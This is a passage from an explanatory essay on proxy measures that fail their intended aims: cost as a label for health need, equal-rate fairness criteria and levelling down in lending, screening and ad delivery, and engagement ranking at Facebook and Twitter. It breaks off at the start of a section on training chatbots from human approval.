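Finding a bad label took a rare dataset and a lot of work, so some researchers have looked for an easier way. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a metric called AEquity, which compares how easily a model can learn a given label for different groups. With only 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, it flagged cost as biased and ranked chronic conditions as the better label. The metric could be useful as an early warning, although someone still has to propose the alternative labels it compares.

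*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label, because cost is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well. That seems right for checks on the whole population. But comparing the health of different groups at the same score is also conventional statistics, and that is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem.

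Checking a model for bias by group is not enough if the check uses the same label the model predicts. A care management model at the University of California, Davis, predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* looked for bias in it by comparing predicted with actual visits across groups defined by race, gender and location. The cost algorithm passed the same kind of test. Hospital and emergency visits are probably closer to need than total cost is, but they also depend on other things, such as whether a patient has a regular doctor.

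Need itself may be the wrong target. Some of the sickest patients may be too ill for extra care to help, though health systems assume they gain most from it. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* studied patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and compared choosing them by risk with choosing them by how much they were likely to benefit. Choosing by benefit was associated with 76.8 fewer emergency visits per 1,000 member-months, against an expected 159.4, and 15.6 fewer hospital stays, against an expected 28.1. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these reductions. It found no significant difference in effect by race, but its estimate for Black patients is imprecise, ranging from 15 to 114 fewer acute care visits.

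### Regulators and the law

The 2019 study did not name the product. Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's health commissioner and its superintendent of financial services wrote to the company's chief executive, asking him to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth defended the product, as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported, even though the researchers had already said that the manufacturer confirmed their findings.

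Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), explicitly bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical algorithms. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

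The duty to look for risky tools fits the cost algorithm badly because the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the algorithm's problem was its label. The algorithm did not use race, so the duty would have covered it only because it used age and sex. A version without those two inputs would not have been covered, though it would still have ranked patients by cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

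In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

It is now less clear how far Section 1557 covers unintended racial discrimination, because the rules under a different law have changed. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and its regulations long covered *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice has a discriminatory effect. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, leaving only intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. Rosenbaum's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title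 VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act* (2026), written before the HHS change, describes disparate impact as a core feature of Section 1557 as well. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI, so the change may affect it too.

Intentional discrimination would be hard to prove in the case of the cost algorithm. Its designers left race out and used cost as the label, as the rest of the industry did. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but a disparity that comes from following standard practice is weak evidence of intent.

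## Fairness measured by equal rates between groups

The researchers who studied the health-cost algorithm found its bias by comparing two groups of patients. Many developers build this kind of comparison into the objective. They choose a rate, such as the share of people a system approves, and adjust the system until the rate is the same in each group. The intended value is fairness, which in practice usually means better treatment for a group the system serves badly. The proxy is the gap between the groups' rates, and a smaller gap counts as more fairness.

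### Four criteria on one table

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 20 would repay a loan, and in group B, 50 would. These shares, 20% and 50%, are the groups' *base rates*. The bank cannot tell exactly who would repay, and it decides as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved | 16 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 4 | 10 |
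| Would default, approved | 16 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 64 | 40 |

Whether the bank is fair depends on which rate one compares.

- *Demographic parity* requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. It approves 32% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails.
- *Equal opportunity*, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), looks only at people who would repay. The bank has to approve the same share of them in each group, a share known as *recall* or the true positive rate. It is 80% in both groups, so the bank passes.
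- *Equalised odds* requires equal recall and also an equal false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves. That is 20% in both groups, so the bank passes again.
- *Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. Of the people to whom a model gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% should repay, whichever group they belong to. This bank's only score is its decision, so approved applicants should repay equally often in both groups. In group B 80% of them do, and in group A only 50%, so it fails.

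### Why the criteria conflict

The bank could not have passed all four tests by choosing its borrowers more cleverly. The odds that an approved applicant repays equal the group's original odds multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. This raises Group B's odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Group A's from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. Equalised odds makes the multiplier the same for both groups, so groups with different base rates will have different repayment rates among borrowers, unless the bank never approves someone who would default.

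Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out this conflict in 2016. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version for scores between 0 and 1 in a paper published in 2017. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who repay, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or y = 1 − x(1 − p)/p. Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the model predicts everyone perfectly.

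Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. The share of a group that the bank approves is the false positive rate plus p times the difference between recall and the false positive rate. If both rates are the same across groups but p differs, the approved shares can match only when recall equals the false positive rate, which means the bank approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

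This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). The tool's maker replied that a given score meant much the same risk for defendants of either race. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending differed between the groups. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both.

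### Levelling down

A developer can have good reasons for choosing a fairness criterion and still meet it in a way that helps nobody. Suppose a system flags patients at risk of lung cancer, and its recall is 0.9 for white patients and 0.7 for Black patients. An optimiser can fully satisfy equal opportunity by lowering recall for white patients to 0.7. The system then misses 20 more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and it finds no more cancers in Black patients.

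Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it *levelling down* when rates are equalised by making performance worse for the better-served group. An equal-rates criterion allows this because it restricts only the difference between groups, so recall of 0.9 for everyone and recall of 0 for everyone both satisfy it. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that passes, and that choice lowers performance for the better-served group.

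At the cut-off that maximises accuracy, the model is almost as likely to be wrong as right about borderline cases, so reversing a few of them barely reduces accuracy. Reversing more means overruling predictions in which the model has more confidence, so each reversal reduces accuracy by more. Suppose the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the change in recall. Closing a 20-point gap by raising only the worse-served group's recall loses 20² = 400 units of accuracy, whereas moving each group by 10 points loses 10² + 10² = 200. The most accurate "fair" system therefore has a recall of 0.8 for everyone, although 0.9 for everyone was available. Missing more cancers among white patients does nothing to improve detection in Black patients. Accuracy is also a poor criterion here because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad.

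Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that it is difficult to determine how often this happens, because researchers usually report the gap between groups and not each group's own rate. When they ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost each time, which is milder than a loss for everyone. For cases where every group loses, they rely on a 2022 study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision lowered average recall for every group. None of those methods had used held-out data to estimate error rates, so they may simply have made the models worse.

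Data in tables, such as credit and income records, seem to behave differently. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried eight methods on 32 tasks, for a total of 256 comparisons. Recall for the privileged group fell significantly in 50.8% of them and rose in 7.4%. For the unprivileged group it rose in 55.5% and fell in 4.3%.

The gains and losses did not cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade. The FairSMOTE method lowered the privileged group's recall by 3.5 points on average and raised the unprivileged group's by 8.1, but it also raised the unprivileged group's false positive rate by 5 points. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method to the unprivileged group alone, that group still benefited, the privileged group lost nothing, and the overall share of favourable decisions rose by only about 0.01.

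Equalised odds is harder to satisfy without making decisions worse. A bank can raise recall in group A by approving more people, but this also raises the group's false positive rate. If the bank has less informative data about group A than about group B, no cut-off gives A both the high recall and the low false positive rate that B has. The bank can then equalise the rates only by making worse decisions about B.

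This probably explains the results in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), which used four prediction tasks from US census surveys to test a method that sets separate cut-offs for each group. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Part of that drop reflects a shift in how many people the model approved. On a measure that gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, the losses were 5.7 points for the whole population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. However, a careful auditor would have rejected nearly all of these systems, because only 1.7% of the cases in which the method narrowed a gap by race or sex stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy.

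### Equal delivery of advertisements

Levelling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case alleging that it discriminated in how it delivered housing advertisements. It agreed to bring the racial and gender make-up of each ad's audience close to that of the people eligible to see it, and built a system that does this by adjusting advertisers' bids.

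Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's mitigation system acting on only one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the racial make-up of the people reached was more than 10% off target without the system and within 10% with it. But on average, the ads the system acted on reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. For a hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of it in four of six tests. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and competition from other advertisers may account for some of the difference.

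The settlement's measure can also be met when an ad reaches groups unequally. It counts impressions (the number of times an ad appears) rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score as perfectly balanced. The target also applies to a percentage of ads, regardless of their size. Meta may exceed the 10% limit on race for 19% of the larger housing ads, and in a sample of political ads, the biggest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues say the terms permit this, but they do not claim that Meta exploits it.

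The higher cost and smaller audience both seem avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative based on splitting an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. In a simulated ad platform, Baumann found that a parity rule reduced the number of ads men saw without increasing the number women saw. Requiring the total number of impressions to stay the same prevented this.

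### Loans that lower credit scores

An equal-rate rule can give a disadvantaged group more loans and still leave it worse off. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank whose lending decisions change its customers' credit scores. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above 2/3. Applicants who are refused a loan keep their scores.

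A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs the probability of repayment, ρ, to be above 4/5 to make a profit. This threshold is stricter than its customers' interests require. Liu and colleagues assume that banks are generally stricter in this way, which implies that a bank pursuing only profit never lowers a group's average score.

Suppose group A consists of five bands of equal size, whose members have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of repaying. The bank lends to the bands in that order.

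| Share of group A with loans | Repayment chance in the last band added | Change in group A's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 |

The first and last columns, when plotted, form what Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*. It rises as long as new borrowers are likely enough to repay, peaks at a lending rate of 40%, and crosses zero at about 65%. Beyond that point lending does *active harm*, which means the group's average score falls. *Relative harm* means the group does worse than it would if the bank only pursued profit. Here a profit-seeking bank would lend to 20% of group A, for a gain of 10.5 points, so relative harm begins at a lending rate of 44%.

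Suppose four-fifths of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 80% of them. Demographic parity forces it to choose one rate for both groups, and the result depends heavily on their relative sizes. If group A makes up 10% of applicants, turning away good customers in group B would cost the bank more than bad loans to group A, so it lends to 80% of both groups, and group A's average score drops by 12 points. If group A makes up 40% of applicants, the bad loans cost more, so the bank lends to 40% of both groups. Group A then gets the best result on its curve, but group B gets half as many loans as before.

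In general, demographic parity does active harm if group A is a small enough minority and the bank's preferred lending rate for group B is above the rate at which group A's curve crosses zero.

Equal opportunity can do harm under a similar condition. In the example with the 10% minority, the bank would lend to 60% of group A and about 77% of group B. Group A's average score would rise by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 under pure profit-seeking. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if its creditworthy members were already more likely to get loans than the other group's. Liu and colleagues found settings in which each rule helps while the other harms, so neither is safer in general.

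They also ran the model on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, with a Black minority of 18% and a white majority of 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity left it about where profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered it. At that ratio, a bank without either rule would refuse anyone with less than a 91% chance of repaying, so a rule that made it lend more reached people whom a loan would help. Such a rule also reaches people whom a loan would help when a bank underestimates how often their group repays, which is a good argument for parity rules where the data are biased.

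These are simulations with assumed gains and losses, and they treat a refused loan as harmless, though a refusal could harm a family that needed the money. Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the parity rule and maximising group A's average score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of the group if the limit allowed it. This approach requires good predictions of outcomes and uses the credit score as a proxy for the borrowers' welfare.

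### Minimum rates and measures of benefit

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. If the cancer system must reach a recall of at least 0.85 for every group, it has to find more cancers in Black patients, and missing more in white patients doesn't help it meet the requirement. On a standard dataset for predicting income, they raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to match that for men without changing the men's rate, but the predictions were less accurate than under ordinary parity. In screening, that would mean more false alarms, and they argue that health systems should pay for the extra follow-up.

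A minimum rate works only if more of the measured thing is good for people. For example, a rule that banks must lend to at least 80% of each group would lower group A's average score by the same 12 points as demographic parity did. Where places are limited, as in a care programme, raising one group's rate also takes places from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some such cases, when one group has an entrenched and unjustified advantage. They also accept it as a form of protest, as when Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry.

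The problem with the loans arises because the measure counts approvals instead of their effects. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) propose that designers first state how much each outcome is worth to the person affected. Demographic parity in effect gives every approval the same worth, including a loan that ends in default. If repayment were valued at +75 and default at −150, the measure would include the damage to group A.

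Designers have to choose a theory of what makes a distribution just. Equality is one option, but it can have terrible results. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If the medicine were divided equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die.

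The main alternatives to egalitarianism have different implications for levelling down. If recall is the benefit, the original cancer system gives 0.9 to one group and 0.7 to the other, while the levelled-down system gives 0.7 to both. Under egalitarianism, the levelled-down system is better. Under *maximin*, which considers only the worst-off group, the two are equal. *Sufficientarianism*, which requires every group to reach some minimum, doesn't distinguish them either, because the lowest figure is 0.7 in both. *Prioritarianism* adds up the benefits but gives more weight to the worst-off. With double weight, the original system scores 2 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.3 and the levelled-down one 2.1. Only prioritarianism counts levelling down as a loss, though maximin and sufficientarianism give no reason to do it.

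Hertweck and colleagues also defend comparisons between groups, arguing that critics misunderstand what the comparisons are for. Theories of justice mostly concern what each individual should receive. No real system delivers exactly that, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others, which Hertweck and colleagues call structural injustice. A gap between group rates is a sign of this injustice, but they warn practitioners not to treat a closed gap as proof that a system is fair.

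This is a convincing case for measuring the gap, and Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that parity measures are useful for diagnosis, but it is a much weaker case for making it an objective to close the gap. A 20-point gap in recall is a reason to investigate why a system misses more cancers in Black patients. The cause may be incomplete records or a scanner that works badly on darker skin. If the developer closes the gap by changing the cut-offs, neither problem is fixed, and the next auditor sees no gap to investigate.

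## Users' benefit measured by engagement

Social media companies know what people do on their sites, but they have no direct measure of whether the time spent there did those people any good. Actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and watching are called *engagement*, and most large platforms rank posts mainly by the engagement they expect from each user. The intended value is the user's benefit, and the proxy is a weighted sum of predicted actions. Facebook's owner, Meta, tells users that its ranking systems help them see the content "most valuable to them".

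### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts, saying the change was for its users' benefit. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that posts likely to start conversations between friends and family would rank higher, leaving less room for publishers and businesses. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. Facebook also had a business motive, which it publicised less. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

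Facebook staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a number. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the scoring system they produced, using internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare (generally one with at least five different words) was worth 30. Facebook could then multiply the total according to the relationship between the two people, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

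Facebook based the weights partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than how. Staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post in response. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting, which was the company's other aim. They did not depend on what a comment said, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

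The change worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, though internal notes disagree about whether they spent more time there. The evidence that users benefited is much weaker. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a *holdout group*, users who had gone six months without it. In another holdout test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

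### Revising the weights

Facebook's formula gave an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, point out that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, although Facebook would then show them more posts like it. By 2019 the company's researchers knew that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality political news.

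Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to 2, and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Closing this part of the gap between engagement and users' benefit took three years, though it apparently required no trade-off.

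Reshares were harder to deal with because they brought in a lot of engagement. A component called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this component for political and health posts made false content spread less, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the company was using the proxy to decide whether to correct it.

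Facebook's penalties for posts it thought harmful did not always keep them from the top of the feed. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of one of these posts, and the remaining half a billion points would still put it at the top.

### Impulse and considered preference

Facebook's commercial interests explain some of this, but engagement can be a bad proxy even for a platform that wants only to benefit its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guests ate the crisps but may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

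In their model, each user has two sets of preferences. The impulsive set responds only to the item on the screen. The considered set looks ahead and counts as what the person really wants. A session goes as follows:

1. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. The time spent on an item would have been worth W elsewhere, so the net gain is v − W.
2. After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items in total.
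3. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to see one more. Each item triggers the impulse with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back.

The expected session length is therefore 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and the expected benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). A user who expects the benefit to be negative doesn't open the app.

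Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants 10 items and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish without improving it.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length chooses the fifth row, where the user gains no more from using it than from staying away. If the platform were any more moreish, the user would quit and engagement would drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks where the user's benefit is zero.

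The platform cannot detect this from session lengths. If it had instead improved its content until the considered self wanted 13 items, with no moreishness, the benefit would be 13 × 0.5 = 6.5, whereas a 13-item session in the table is worth 2.

Platforms need not remove everything moreish, because enjoyable content is often moreish too. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p. The benefit then climbs from 5 to a maximum of about 9.7, when p is 0.68 and the user views about 12 items, before falling to zero at about 24 items. A designer who compared engagement with benefit early on would see both rising.

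Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or holds the considered self's interest for longer while giving it less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

The model assumes that only considered preferences count. Someone who regrets an evening of cat videos may still have enjoyed it, but the model gives that enjoyment no weight. It also assumes that people predict their own behaviour well enough to stay away from a platform that would leave them worse off, which limits the harm a platform can do. If people predict their behaviour badly, that limit doesn't hold.

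### Publishers write for the formula

In the model, the platform chooses from a fixed stock of content, but on real platforms publishers and politicians learn what the ranking rewards and produce it. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Facebook had foreseen the crudest version, posts that goad people into commenting, and Mosseri promised to keep demoting them.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that MSI was rewarding divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care were struggling. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest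 in complaining. But a Facebook researcher who looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites that November also found that the more negative comments a post received, the more clicks its link got.

Political parties reported similar pressure. Hagey and Horwitz report that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an incentive to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. Still, the admission was unflattering, and Facebook's researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India.

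This second mechanism also weakens the evidence from holdout groups. People in the holdout group get a different ranking but see posts by the same publishers. If all the publishers' posts have become angrier, both groups' feeds get worse, and comparing the groups will not reveal the decline. MSI could therefore have harmed everyone even though Facebook found that it made no difference to well-being.

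### An audit of Twitter

In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement on Twitter, now called X, also differs from what users say they want.

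In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and saying whether they wanted to see similar tweets. The newest tweets make a good baseline because people choose whom to follow, so any difference from them comes from the algorithm.

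The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

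Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the newest tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest. Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets at least, higher engagement came with a selection that users said they liked less.

One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. The resulting feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. However, nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed people asked for was more pleasant partly because fewer people in it disagreed with them.

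The small pool of tweets may partly explain this drawback. The algorithm had picked half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side.

### Feeds ranked by other measures

Some platforms consider who engages with a post as well as how many people do. *Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that attracted a politically mixed audience were more respectful and of higher quality than those that attracted one side.

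Other platforms add a score for the quality of the post, or predict how users would answer a survey question such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held already used such predictions. Few people answer surveys, so the platform has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers.

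Short tests can make these alternatives look worse than they are. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it was higher than in the holdout group. Facebook removed some quality measures from a random group's feeds, and the group was more active after one month but less active after two years. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which is long enough to measure the loss in engagement but not the later gain.

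Part of the problem is that short-run engagement is a bad proxy even for long-run use, and platforms have good reason to fix that. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than likes and other engagement did. Adding predicted answers to the ranking improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day experiment. But the question measures what the company wants, which is for users to return, and a user may truthfully say that she will while wishing that she wouldn't.

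Independent researchers have tested rankings with aims other than engagement. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. Moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down changed how people felt about the other party, and moving hostile posts down did not reduce liking and sharing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the method to several platforms in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people. Each person received either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives. The main result is that alternative ranking can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

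Simply switching off the algorithm seems to do less. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. For people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on their well-being or on polarisation. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change their political views, partly because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

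### What engagement reveals about users

Economists often trust what people do over what they say, and there is a good case for doing so here. People return more to feeds ranked by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. At least some of the extra use under engagement ranking probably reflected something that people valued.

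Chronological feeds can also be worse than ranked ones. Facebook's chronological feed contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources than its normal feed. However, this comparison makes ranking by engagement look better than it is, because Facebook's normal ranking also included measures of quality.

The model of impulsive and considered preferences supports a limited version of the defence. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and every item is about equally valuable. These conditions might hold for a site for recipes or lectures, but it is hard to believe that they hold for a general feed that mixes friends' news with political arguments and videos made to go viral.

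Experiments have not shown that engagement ranking makes people unhappy, so engagement is not a proven proxy failure for well-being. Changes in ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which even large experiments have trouble detecting. The Facebook and X experiments do show that engagement can rise with no measurable gain in well-being, which is a serious problem for a company that justifies its ranking by the good it does.

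Some kinds of engagement seem to reveal more about users' values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to them. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts by accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

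Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies hardly correlated with them at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to posts to object to them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who argue with a post may be shown more posts like it.

Epstein and colleagues have not shown that replies cause the mismatch. Only 6.8% of the 961 analysable engagements they recorded were replies, so this part of the finding probably rests on about 65 replies. But it fits what happened at Facebook, where the ranking could weight a comment 30 times as heavily as a like. Both companies had a sound commercial reason for these weights. People who work on ranking find that actions requiring more effort, such as writing a long comment, are better signs that a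 user will keep coming back, although users put that effort into arguments as well as into conversations with friends.

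## Helpfulness measured by human approval

Developers want their chatbots to be helpful, but nobody can calculate how much an answer helped the person who asked. It is much easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer, or to count clicks on a thumbs-up button, so developers train chatbots to earn approval as a proxy for helpfulness. Because a chatbot writes its own answers, while a social media feed can only choose among existing posts, training can lead the chatbot to kinds of answer that were very rare when the developers chose their measure.

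### From comparisons to an objective

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. A language model that can already follow instructions writes several answers to each of many prompts. This starting model is the reference policy, π₀.
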